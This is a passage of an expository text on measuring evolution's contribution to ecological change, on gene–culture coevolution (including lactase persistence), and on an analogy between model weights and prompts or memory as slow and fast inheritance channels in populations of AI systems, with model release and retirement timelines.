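evolution = ½ × [(X₂₁ − X₁₁) + (X₂₂ − X₁₂)] = ½ × (0.20 + 0.25) = +0.225

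The two contributions add up to −0.05, the observed change from 0.50 to 0.45. Someone who looked only at rotifer growth would miss that the algae had become much scarcer and much easier to digest. In *Does rapid evolution matter?*, Ellner, Geber and Hairston (2011) suggest that evolution may be most important when it is least visible, as it is here.

Percentages of the net change are not useful when the contributions oppose each other. In this example, evolution would account for −450% of the change and ecology for 550%. It is clearer to compare the sizes of the two contributions, and evolution's is 82% as large as ecology's.

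The effect of density also depends on which clones are present. The difference between −0.25 and −0.30 is an interaction of 0.05, and averaging assigns half of it to each factor. If the researcher instead measured both effects from the conditions on date 1, ecology would contribute −0.30, evolution +0.20 and their interaction +0.05.

### Estimates from finches, copepods and rotifers

Hairston and colleagues applied their method to one model and two long-term field records. The table uses their results as Govaert (2018), in *Eco-evolutionary partitioning metrics*, describes them:

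| Case | X | Trait | Ecological factor | Evolution's contribution compared with ecology's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ground finch in the Galápagos | Population growth rate | Beak shape and body size | Seed density and fraction of large seeds | 2.2 times as large |
| A freshwater copepod (a small crustacean) | Yearly production of dormant eggs per head | Date of the switch to dormant eggs | Predation by fish | About one quarter |
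| Abrams and Matsuda's predator–prey model | Predators' growth rate per head | Prey vulnerability | Prey abundance | 63% |

These figures are ratios of evolution's contribution to ecology's, not shares of the total. If we ignore sign and add the two contributions, evolution makes up about 69% of the total for the finches, 20% for the copepods and 39% in the model.

Both field populations evolved relatively quickly by the usual measure, trait change in standard deviations per generation. But evolution had a much larger relative effect in the finches than in the copepods, so fast trait change alone does not show that evolution has a large ecological effect. The two populations are also a poor guide to what is typical, because Hairston and colleagues needed long records of both traits and ecology, which biologists had collected for few populations. The 63% comes from a model and is mainly a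 demonstration of the method.

Becks and colleagues (2012) applied the method to their chemostats of rotifers and *Chlamydomonas*. Govaert, Pantel and De Meester write in *Quantifying eco-evolutionary contributions to trait divergence in spatially structured systems* that, over 90 days, evolution of the algae's defence affected rotifer growth more than changes in algal numbers did. This is stronger evidence than the single-clone comparisons alone, because it measures how much evolution mattered while the populations were changing. But like other chemostat results, it is a poor guide to how much evolution matters in lakes.

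Two other teams measured the ecological outcome directly for each combination of genetic and environmental states, without using a particular trait. In one experiment, a plant population's evolutionary response to drought affected soil microbes about as much as drought itself did. The other experiment used outdoor tanks of zooplankton (small drifting animals), including the water flea *Daphnia magna*. The mix of species depended about as much on whether *Daphnia* had adapted to fish or to water plants as on whether the team added fish or plants to the tanks.

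### When the trait change is only partly inherited

The original Geber method counts all trait change as evolution. This was reasonable for the *Chlamydomonas* experiment, where the differences in defence were heritable, but it is wrong for many wild animals, whose traits also change through plasticity. Govaert reports that a 2009 study of five populations of hoofed mammals raised this problem. The study found that changes in birth weight and in the environment contributed about equally to population growth, but it could not determine how much of the change in birth weight was genetic.

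Ellner and colleagues therefore added a third term. If the average trait is the sum of an inherited part a and a non-inherited part p, the partition becomes:

dX/dt = (∂X/∂a × da/dt) + (∂X/∂p × dp/dt) + (∂X/∂e × de/dt)

Suppose sheep become 2 kg heavier, 0.5 kg of the gain is inherited, and each kilogram adds 0.02 to the population's yearly growth rate. The original method would estimate evolution's contribution as 0.04, four times the correct value of 0.01. The method can also underestimate evolution's contribution. If genetic change added 2 kg while poor food removed 2 kg, the average weight would stay the same, and the estimate would be zero.

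In a later study of wild bighorn sheep, changes in body mass affected population growth about as much as changes in age structure or population density did. But most of the change in mass was not heritable, so the result was mainly evidence that body condition affects sheep numbers, not that evolution does.

### The Price equation for lineages

Separating a and p requires a way to partition the trait change itself. One option is the Price equation, which George Price, who also helped to introduce the ESS, published in 1970. In the version for asexual populations, each lineage j has a share qⱼ of the population and an average trait value zⱼ. A second index gives the date. The change in the population's average trait is then:

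Δz = Σ zⱼ₂ × (qⱼ₂ − qⱼ₁) + Σ qⱼ₁ × (zⱼ₂ − zⱼ₁)

Both sums are over all lineages. The first is lineage sorting, the change in the average caused by some lineages becoming more common and others rarer. The second is change within lineages.

In the pond described earlier, the tough algal clone goes from 10% of the cells to 60%. If its food value stays at 0.1 while the tender clone's falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the average food value falls from 0.91 to 0.38, a change of −0.53. Lineage sorting contributes 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.35, and change within lineages contributes 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18.

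The equation cannot show why the tender clone's food value fell. The cells may have responded to chemicals from rotifers, which would be plasticity, or a mutation may have spread unnoticed within the clone. The equation also requires each descendant to belong to only one ancestral lineage. Clones meet this requirement, and successive versions of an AI system can, but an animal with two parents may descend from two lineages. Researchers can instead group sexually reproducing animals by a visible genotype, such as coat colour in wolves, but the first term then measures changes in the shares of those groups.

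### Reaction norms

A reaction norm describes how the trait of a genotype or population depends on the environment. To measure one, researchers grow organisms from both dates under the conditions of both dates. With the same indices as before, the change in the average trait is:

Δz = (z₁₂ − z₁₁) + (z₂₁ − z₁₁) + [(z₂₂ − z₂₁) − (z₁₂ − z₁₁)]

The first term is the plasticity of the original population, or how much its trait would have changed without evolution. The second is evolution of the average trait under the original conditions. The third is evolution of plasticity, meaning the later population responds differently to the same environmental change.

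Researchers used this method on the water fleas they had revived from the Belgian fish pond. As fish became common, evolution of plasticity contributed more to trait change than evolution of the average traits did. The animals had evolved a different response to chemicals released by fish. When fish stocking later declined, evolution of the average traits contributed more. Comparing average traits alone would not have revealed this difference between the two periods.

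The method uses population averages, so it also works for sexual species. But those averages don't separate the spread of existing lineages from genetic change within lineages.

*Eco‐evolutionary partitioning metrics* (Govaert, Pantel and De Meester, 2016) compares the two methods and combines them in the Price–Reaction–Norm equation. Like the Price equation, it first separates lineage sorting from change within lineages. It then uses each lineage's reaction norm to divide the change within lineages into plasticity, genetic change and evolution of plasticity.

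The pond example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose the old tender clone has a food value of 0.9 under the new conditions, and the new tender clone has the same value under the old conditions. Then half of the clone's fall from 1.0 to 0.8 is plastic and half is genetic, and its plasticity has not evolved.

| Component | Price equation | Reaction norms | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
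| Lineage sorting | −0.35 | Not separated | −0.35 |
| Change within lineages | −0.18 | Not separated | Divided among the rows below |
| Plasticity | Not separated | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Evolution of the average trait | Not separated | −0.49 | −0.09 (within lineages only) |
| Evolution of plasticity | Not separated | +0.05 | 0 |
| Total | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

The reaction-norm method finds an evolutionary change in plasticity even though neither clone's plasticity changed. The population became less plastic because the tender clone, the only one that responds to the environment, became rarer. This is a real change in the population, but a researcher could mistake it for a change within the clones.

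The combined method needs far more data because researchers must know each lineage's share of the population and measure its trait in both environments. This is feasible for water fleas or algae but not for most large mammals, so biologists usually estimate genetic change in those mammals from the family trees of individually marked animals.

The combined method also works for communities, where the average trait can change because one species replaces another. Govaert describes an experiment with two *Daphnia* species and their hybrid at four food levels. In the Price equation, most of the change in age at first reproduction came from shifts in the proportions of these three groups. The combined method showed that, at some food levels, much of that contribution came from an interaction between these shifts and lineage sorting within each group.

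### Different methods on the same data

van Benthem, Bruijning and colleagues, in *Disentangling evolutionary, plastic and demographic processes underlying trait dynamics*, tested four methods on a simulated animal population whose food became scarcer. They analysed 40 years, or about 13 generations, and repeated each of four scenarios 100 times. The scenarios differed in whether large animals survived and reproduced better, and in whether genetic differences caused about 50% or 8% of the variation in body size.

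When selection favored large size and heritability was high, the animals' average genetic value for birth size rose by 0.62 units, while their average body size fell by 0.16. Evolution and food shortage had opposite effects, as evolution and density did in the two-date example.

The four methods differed in how much their estimates of evolution's contribution depended on heritability. Two of them, an age-structured version of the Price equation and a related population model, gave similar estimates of the contribution from selection whether heritability was high or low. The Geber method and a statistical model based on family trees gave much larger estimates when heritability was high. This is because the first two measure selection itself, which acts on all trait differences, while the other two measure the inherited response to selection. Both kinds of estimate can be correct, but researchers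 should not pool them as if they measured the same thing.

One disagreement with the simulation arose because the family-tree model treated a mother's influence on her offspring's size as fixed, although in the simulation this influence weakened as mothers became smaller. The model therefore estimated a genetic decline even in the scenarios without selection. The Geber analysis used that model's genetic values, so it offset this error by overestimating the contribution of plasticity. When van Benthem and colleagues used the true genetic values from the simulation, the contribution of plasticity changed from mostly positive to negative in every scenario. Field biologists do not have the true values to check against, so they could miss this kind of error.

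Some results also depend on which population is treated as the starting point. In the pond example, the Price equation multiplies changes in the clones' shares by their later food values, which gives −0.35 for lineage sorting and −0.18 for change within lineages. Using the earlier food values would give −0.45 and −0.08. For changes over time, the earlier population is a natural starting point. But when biologists compare two lakes, neither population may be the ancestor of the other. One option Govaert and colleagues recommend is to average over both directions, which for the pond gives −0.40 and −0.13. The Geber method already averages in this way, so its result does not depend on which population comes first.

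### What a partition depends on

Even with perfect data, there is no single figure for how much evolution contributes to a population's ecology. The answer depends first on which variable is chosen as X. Ellner and colleagues analysed examples with fish, birds and zooplankton and found that evolution's contribution varied widely, even among variables that responded to the same evolutionary change. For instance, a larger beak might greatly improve a finch's survival in a dry year but have no effect on how many eggs it lays in a wet one. A study that reports only the variable most affected by evolution will exaggerate evolution's importance.

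It also depends on the time interval. Take the earlier formula for rotifer growth, 0.01 × z × N − 0.5, and suppose the algae go through a cycle in four steps:

1. Their density doubles from 100 to 200 while their food value is 0.4, which raises the growth rate by 0.4.
2. Their food value doubles to 0.8, which raises it by another 0.8.
3. Their density falls back to 100, which lowers it by 0.8.
4. Their food value falls back to 0.4, which lowers it by 0.4.

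A comparison of the first and last days gives zero for both evolution and ecology, because everything is back where it began. Adding up the steps gives +0.4 for evolution and −0.4 for ecology. Adding up their absolute values gives 1.2 for each. All three calculations are correct, but only the last shows how much each factor moved the growth rate during the cycle. Selection on the Galápagos finches' beaks also reverses, so the finch study estimated the contributions for each year, which Schoener shows in a graph.

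Omitted factors are a more serious problem for field data. Suppose large beaks raise a finch population's yearly growth rate by 0.1 and the absence of a competing species raises it by 0.2. If the competitor was absent in exactly the years when beaks were large, an analysis that omits it will attribute the full 0.3 to large beaks. The finch study described the environment using two measures of seed supply, so its estimate could contain this kind of error. More years of data would help only if beak size and the competitor's presence stopped changing together.

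### Why a partition cannot replace a control

A partition also does not show what would have happened without evolution. In the two-date example, evolution contributed +0.225 to rotifer growth because the algae became easier to digest. But better-fed rotifers multiply faster and eat more algae, so evolution probably also caused part of the fall in algal density that the Geber method counts as ecology.

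Comparison with a control culture in which the algae could not evolve would include this indirect effect. The control's rotifers would have had less digestible food, so they would have multiplied more slowly and left more algae. If their growth rate on date 2 were 0.35, the total effect of evolution would be 0.45 − 0.35 = +0.10, less than half of the direct contribution. The partition measures the effect of the new clones at a given density, while the comparison with the control measures the effect of letting the algae evolve at all. These two effects can differ greatly in a feedback loop.

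The four values in the two-date table can still be experimental evidence if researchers measure all of them. For example, growing rotifers on old and new algae at the same density tests one half of the loop under controlled conditions. Values from a regression on field records are weaker evidence because the regression may leave out an important factor.

A partition also cannot forecast the next change by itself. Govaert points out that these methods use trait values from the start and end of a period, but no information on how the trait affects fitness. In the pond, the Price equation shows that the tough clone spread, but to predict whether it will keep spreading, researchers need to know its growth advantage at the current numbers of rotifers and algae. They therefore need a dynamic model to make predictions, and can use partitions to check whether the model gives evolution and ecology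 the right weight.

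## Genes and culture as two inheritance systems with different speeds

The methods in the previous section count a trait change without a genetic basis as plasticity, which usually ends with the individual. But people also pass on behaviour through learning instead of genes, which is called cultural transmission. A method of making cheese, for example, can last for a hundred generations this way. Cultural transmission is a second inheritance system that can work much faster than genetic inheritance, and the two can affect each other.

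### Dual inheritance theory

Two pairs of researchers developed the mathematical theory. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a simple model of cultural transmission in 1973, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published their first paper on the subject in 1976. Both pairs started from the standard models of population genetics, according to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about*. Some earlier writers had assumed that genetic and cultural evolution conflict. According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, Boyd and Richerson thought this assumption was premature and wanted to study the simplest possible models of how the two interact.

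Human genes pass only from parent to child, but people can acquire culture by several routes. In *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*, Feldman and Laland (1996) list learning from parents, unrelated elders, peers, or a few prominent individuals, and copying the majority.

A practice that children learn only from a parent spreads no faster than a gene and is easily lost. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, modelled a skill that nobody has at birth and that one parent teaches. Suppose skilled people survive 1 + s times as well as others, and the child of a skilled teacher learns with probability L. If everyone learns equally well, the skilled share k of the next generation is:

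next k = (1 + s) × L × k / (1 + s × k)

The skill persists only if (1 + s) × L is greater than 1, where s is the survival advantage it gives and L is the fraction of skilled parents' children who learn it. With a survival advantage of 5%, the share of the population that has the skill settles at 58% if 98% of these children learn it, and at 16% if 96% do. If only 95% learn it, the skill dies out.

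Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza also let the probability of learning a skill depend on a gene. An allele that makes learning easier can then spread because the skill aids survival, even if the allele has no other effect on survival.

### A model with one gene and one practice

When people also learn from their peers, a practice can spread within a generation. A minimal model needs three quantities: the share p of people who carry a gene, the share c who follow a practice, and the share x who do both. Suppose the gene helps only people who follow the practice. With time in generations:

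dp/dt = s × x × (1 − p)

dc/dt = b × c × (1 − c) − a × c + s × x × (1 − c)

dx/dt = b × c × (p − x) − a × x + s × x × (1 − x)

- s is the growth advantage of people who have both the gene and the practice.
- b is the rate at which people copy the practice from those around them.
- a is the rate at which people give it up.

The model is haploid, meaning that each person has one copy of the gene, and children start out with their parent's gene and practice.

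Suppose b is 0.5 per year and a is 0.25 per year, or 14 and 7 per generation of 28 years. The share of people who follow the practice then levels off at 1 − a/b, or 50%, where people adopt it as often as they abandon it. Starting from 1%, the share reaches 45% in about 24 years, less than one generation.

Learning from peers also breaks up any association between the gene and the practice. The difference between x and p × c shrinks at a rate of b × c + a, so it halves in about 17 months. Selection rebuilds the association far too slowly to matter, and x is therefore almost exactly p × c. The first equation becomes:

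dp/dt = s × c × p × (1 − p)

The gene's effective advantage is therefore s times the practice's share. The time it needs to rise from 1% to 50% is ln(99)/(s × c), which gives the following results for s = 0.05:

| Share of people who follow the practice | Effective advantage of the gene | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 92 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 184 | 5,100 |
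| 10% | 0.005 | 919 | 25,700 |

If generations do not overlap, the first two figures rise by about two generations each.

This calculation assumes a separation of timescales. It fails if people learn only from their parents, because carriers may then follow the practice more often than other people. If 80% of carriers follow it, compared with 50% of the whole population, the gene's effective advantage is 0.04 instead of 0.025.

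The share of people who follow the practice can also depend on how common the gene is, which creates a feedback loop. If the share rises from 50% when nobody carries the gene to 100% when everybody does, the gene takes 162 generations to spread from 1% to 50%, instead of 184 without the feedback. The loop speeds up evolution only a little at first, because a rare gene has little effect on that share.

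### How much faster is culture?

Measured rates support the assumption that culture usually changes faster than genes. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) compares changes in human technologies with changes in animals' bodies. Both seem faster when measured over shorter intervals, as in the fossil record, so comparing recent inventions with ancient bones would exaggerate the difference. Cultural change was still faster after Perreault corrected for this and for generation time.

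According to Feldman and Laland, models show that learning from others has no benefit over genetic inheritance in a constant environment. If the environment changes very quickly, what parents know is out of date, and trial and error works better. Learning from parents is most useful when change is too fast for genetic evolution to keep up but slow enough that parents and children live under similar conditions.

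A practice can also spread because the people who follow it multiply, and population growth then matters as much as learning. Kenichi Aoki and colleagues modelled the spread of farming into land occupied by hunter-gatherers. In their model, the original farmers and their descendants grow at rate r₁, hunter-gatherers who have taken up farming grow at rate r₂, the land supports L hunter-gatherers, and contact with farmers converts them at rate e. If r₁ is greater than r₂ + e × L, the original farmers' descendants lead the advance. If it is smaller, converts can lead it, provided that conversion is not too rare. For example, if r₁ is 3% a year and r₂ is 2%, the model favours the original farmers when conversion adds 0.5 percentage points to the converts' growth rate, and favours the converts when it adds 2. The genes of the resulting farming population could therefore differ greatly depending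 on which group leads the advance.

### Dairying and lactase persistence

The best-known case of genes and culture evolving together is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the milk sugar lactose, but most people stop producing much of it as they grow up. Others keep producing it, a trait called lactase persistence. Feldman and Laland report that more than 90% of people can digest lactose in some populations with a history of dairying, but typically fewer than 20% can in populations without one.

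*A stochastic model of gene-culture coevolution suggested by the "culture historical hypothesis"* (Aoki 1986) modelled the idea that dairying created the selection for lactase persistence. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza later built a model in which people with the persistence gene were also more likely to use milk. In their model, the gene could become common within 300 generations, roughly the time since dairying began, if nearly all children of milk users became users themselves. If many did not, the gene needed a very large selective advantage to become common in that time.

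Ancient DNA supports the order of events that these models assume. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence that the main European variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant became reasonably common only by about 2000 BC. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that by AD 1200, 72% of people in a medieval German sample had lactase persistence, about the same as today.

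If milk was useful mainly as food, selection for lactase persistence should have been stronger where people used more milk. Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, using 6,899 animal-fat residues in pottery from 554 sites and DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people. They let the strength of selection vary with the local share of milk fat in the pots, and compared this model with one in which selection was constant across places and times. Milk use explained the spread of the gene no better than constant selection did. Simulations indicated that their method would have detected a relationship if there had been one.

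Data from living people also give little support to the older explanation. Among about 333,000 participants in UK Biobank, a health study, 92% of those without the persistence gene mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The gene had no meaningful association with survival or number of children.

Evershed and colleagues propose that milk was dangerous only in bad times, because the diarrhoea it caused was unpleasant for healthy people but could kill those who were starving or already ill. They used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease. The genetic data were 689 times as probable if selection varied with the population swings as they were under constant selection, and 284 times as probable if it varied with settlement density.

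These ratios are large, but they compare statistical models, not deaths from milk. Famine and disease are hard to separate from other things that vary with population. Sunlight also explained the data better than constant selection, which fits an older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D in the north. However, sunlight and migration patterns both vary with latitude.

In the minimal model, this explanation means that c was high from early on and s varied. A gene with a 15% advantage in one generation out of ten, and none in the others, averages an advantage of about 1.5% per generation, which is within the 1.1–1.7% range that Evershed and colleagues estimated for their whole sample. Records of milk use alone would not reveal such selection.

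The evidence for a full feedback loop is also weaker than the case's reputation suggests. In the traditional account, the spread of lactase persistence made people rely more on milk, which strengthened selection for persistence. But Evershed and colleagues found that milk was widespread when almost nobody had the gene. Dairying is also common on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common (Callaway 2022, *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*). The definition of feedback used for guppies and water fleas requires effects in both directions. Lactase persistence is good evidence that a cultural practice can affect genetic evolution, but poor evidence that the genetic change affected the practice in return. Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *Not by Selection Alone*, still call it a textbook example of gene–culture coevolution, but they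 observe that researchers have often relaxed that requirement.

### Culture can speed, block or oppose genetic selection

Farming has sped up genetic change in other ways. In parts of West Africa, people cut down trees to grow yams, which leaves standing water where mosquitoes breed. The resulting malaria favours the sickle-cell gene, because one copy protects against the disease. Feldman and Laland report that the gene is more common among yam growers than in otherwise similar populations.

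A preference for sons can produce even stronger selection. Suppose a couple would otherwise have three sons and three daughters but want three sons for every daughter, so they abort or kill two daughters and have no more children. They raise four children instead of six, so their fitness is two-thirds that of impartial parents. In a model by Kumm, Laland and Feldman, genes that affect the sex of children can change substantially within a few generations if all parents behave this way. Couples who tend to conceive sons lose fewer children, so selection favours conceiving sons. If parents instead raise their proportion of sons by a fixed amount and replace the daughters they lose, selection favours conceiving daughters.

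The same model can also produce very slow evolution. When the preference changes in response to the genes, both oscillate and may take several thousand generations to settle.

Culture can also protect people from selection. Fermenting milk into yoghurt reduces its lactose, so people who cannot digest fresh milk can eat yoghurt. If 80% of people ferment their milk and the persistence gene helps only the rest, the gene's average advantage falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and it takes 460 generations instead of 92 to rise from 1% to 50%. Kendal writes in the encyclopedia entry *Gene-Culture Coevolution* that medicine can similarly shield harmful gene variants from selection.

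A practice can spread even if it causes people to have fewer children. In the minimal model, a rare practice grows at a rate of b − a minus the reduction it causes in the reproductive rate. A fitness of 0.667 corresponds to a reduction of about 0.4 per generation, while b − a in the earlier example is 7, so copying easily outweighs the lost births. If people learned the practice only from their parents, it would decline.

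Kendal also describes a case that comes closer to a full feedback loop, although the genes are those of bacteria, not humans. Doctors and patients learn to use antibiotics, which favours resistant bacteria, and people can then respond to the resistance by using antibiotics less.

### Weights as the slow channel, text as the fast one

AI systems based on language models also have a slow and a fast way to change. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Meanwhile, the system's behaviour can change through its instructions (the prompt), its stored memories, and text it reads from people or other AI systems.

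Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed AI agents will undergo cultural evolution. Agents differ because they have different underlying models and prompts, they exchange information through language, and users and companies favour those that do their tasks well. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that the text people and AI systems put on the internet may already be the start of a culture that AI systems can build on.

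The formula for effective advantage applies to some comparisons between versions of a model. If a new version is 5% better at a task because it uses stored notes well, but only half of its users turn memory on, its average advantage is 2.5%. Changes in users' habits could double that advantage or remove it, even if the weights stayed the same.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) divides the two channels differently, comparing genes to an AI system's code and hardware design, and culture to the data it learns from during training or in use. The weights are then a product of both, as an adult's abilities are a product of genes and upbringing. This better describes where a model's abilities come from, because a model learns most of what it knows from human text. But separating weights from prompts and memory is more useful for questions about speed, because usually only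 prompts and memory change between releases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

What people learn during their lives does not rewrite the genes they pass on. AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned, because developers can train the next model on the outputs of the current one. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games. It searched for better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, trained the network on the results, and repeated the process until it played better than any human, without changing its basic design.

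A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of responses in which a model shows some behaviour without help from memory or shared text, and c the share in which it shows the behaviour in use. If a fraction m of the relevant training examples for the next version comes from such use, and training reproduces the behaviour in proportion to the examples, then:

next p = (1 − m) × p + m × c

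Suppose p is 2%, c is 60% and m is 10%. In the next version, p starts at 7.8%, even if the behaviour has no advantage. If c stays at 60%, p reaches 31%, halfway from 2% to 60%, in about seven releases. A gene with an advantage of 0.05 that helped only the 60% of people who followed a practice would need 103 generations to go from 2% to 31%.

Real training is less predictable than this formula suggests. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own unselected output can stop improving the model and even make it worse, while several methods of choosing or improving the outputs have worked. Developers also have some control over the fraction m. If filtering reduces it from 10% to 1%, the same change takes 69 releases.

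Gradual spread is also a poor description of how weights change, because developers choose the changes. A company can replace an old version with a new one for all its users in a day. It can also remove a popular behaviour or introduce one nobody asked for. Vallinder and Hughes point out that human culture often involves deliberate selection and design too. For AI systems, however, designers control both channels, and the slow channel is slow mainly because training is expensive and companies release models on a schedule.

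Between releases, all copies of one version of an AI model have the same weights. They resemble a single algal clone, so any differences among them must come from prompts, memory, tools, chance or the text they read. Selection among the copies can therefore act only on the faster inheritance system, although users can still switch between companies' models.

The fast channel also runs through people. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people depend more and more on AI to create, pass on and select their culture. People may then publish a phrase or method they copied from a model, and a later model may learn it from them. A filter that removes only text written by AI would not block this route.

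Developers can test whether a behaviour has entered a model's weights by giving the old and new versions of the model the same prompt and an empty memory. This resembles the experiments that raised water fleas from different decades under identical conditions. If only the new version shows the behaviour, the difference lies in the weights. To learn whether the behaviour came from text produced during use, they would also have to train a version without that text.

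## What changes in populations of AI systems, and how fast

Before comparing the slow and fast changes in a population of AI systems with ecological change, a researcher must decide what counts as an individual, a lineage and an environment. Companies announce when they release and retire models, so some of the rates of change are public, but they rarely publish how many copies of each model are running.

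### The parts of an AI population

The simplest individual is a running copy, meaning one instance of a model at work on a conversation or task. The other parts follow from this choice:

| Biological population | Population of AI systems | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A running copy, with its instructions, memory and tools | Records of conversations and tasks |
| Abundance | The number of running copies, or each version's share of use | Requests, users or downloads |
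| Lineage | A version and the models that developers derive from it | Family trees of published models |
| Heritable trait | Behaviour that later copies or versions take over through weights, memory or text | Responses to the same test prompts on different dates |
| Environment | Users, rival systems, safeguards, prices and the supply of computing power | A separate measure for each |

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an old version and 1,000 of a new one. If demand doubles and the company runs 2,000 of each, the change is purely ecological. If it instead runs 500 of the old version and 1,500 of the new one, the population has evolved by lineage sorting, although its size is still 2,000. A provider can start or stop thousands of copies within minutes.

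The best public data on abundance are download counts from Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for others to use and modify. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of downloads are of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. Another 16% are of models that went through a further round of general training, and 4% are of compressed copies, so descendants of other models make up a large share of downloads. But downloads are only a rough measure of how many copies are running, since one company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while another downloads it every night for automated tests.

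A product name is also a rough guide to lineage. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each with new training that changed the weights but not the name. Researchers who group copies by name should therefore expect change within versions as well as between them.

### Selection without reproduction

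An organism that leaves more offspring makes its type more numerous and contributes more to later generations. For AI models these are separate outcomes. Users and corporate buyers influence how much a version runs, but running more copies of it does not produce a successor. Developers decide which model to build on, and may instead start from scratch.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded was a program that detects explicit images, but the one with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Which of these biologists would call the "fittest" depends on whether they count individuals (downloads) or descendants.

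Selection also happens before release. A developer trains several candidate models, compares their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and releases one. Most of the others never reach users. Benchmarks therefore affect which models are available, and the published scores then influence which ones buyers try.

Developers also decide when to retire models, and a model's popularity offers only limited protection. In May 2026, OpenAI gave limited usage as a reason for retiring two older models (*GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*, 2026). In November, it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December and that it would generally keep retiring models two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that some users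 objected, saying GPT-5.6 wrote better than its replacement. We can't tell from a few social media posts how many users agreed, but a rule based on age would remove a model even if most did.

Under OpenAI's policy, when the company ends programmers' access to a model, the descendants that customers have fine-tuned from it stop working on the same day. A model whose weights are public can stay in use after its developer loses interest in it, because anyone with a suitable computer can keep running it.

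### Release and retirement dates

The lead among AI models on combined benchmark scores changes hands every few weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures, from the middle of 2026, measure how fast better competitors appear, not how fast users switch to them.

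Versions stay in use much longer than they stay in the lead. The table follows five OpenAI models in ChatGPT and in the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's notices, including *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and from Epoch AI, Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) and news reports. The API dates come from two TecAdmin guides for programmers, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) and *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

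| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months | January 2027 (planned) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 26 August 2026 (planned) | 16 months | 11 December 2026 (planned) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 (planned) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 6 months | No date as of 1 December 2026 |
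| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 (planned) | Just under 6 months | No date as of 1 December 2026 |

Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* is the source for the October date, but it reported the announcement before the removal was due. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October do not mention the removal. GPT-5.5 had probably been removed by late November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for the newer GPT-5.6, because the company usually retires older models first.

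How long a model version lasts depends on where people use it. GPT-5 lasted six months in ChatGPT, but OpenAI planned to keep it in the API for 16 months. Anthropic likewise tentatively planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API about 14 months after its release. Businesses that build software on a model need time to test a replacement, and OpenAI usually gives them six months' notice. It gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026).

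Developers can release new versions much faster than they retire old ones. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol in its products for office work and programming on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. Several versions are therefore available at once. This is a form of standing variation, because users can shift from one version to another without waiting for a developer to train a new one.

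Some of these shifts happen without users choosing them. Google planned to start automatically sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1 December 2026.

### Changes within hours and days

Agents can exchange a great deal of text between two model releases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted over 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents sent through a shared message board in less than a week in July 2026. That is about 58 per agent, and at least 10,000 a day for the group. At that rate, the group would exchange almost half a million in the seven weeks that a typical leader stays on top of Epoch AI's index. These counts do not measure how much any agent's behaviour changed.

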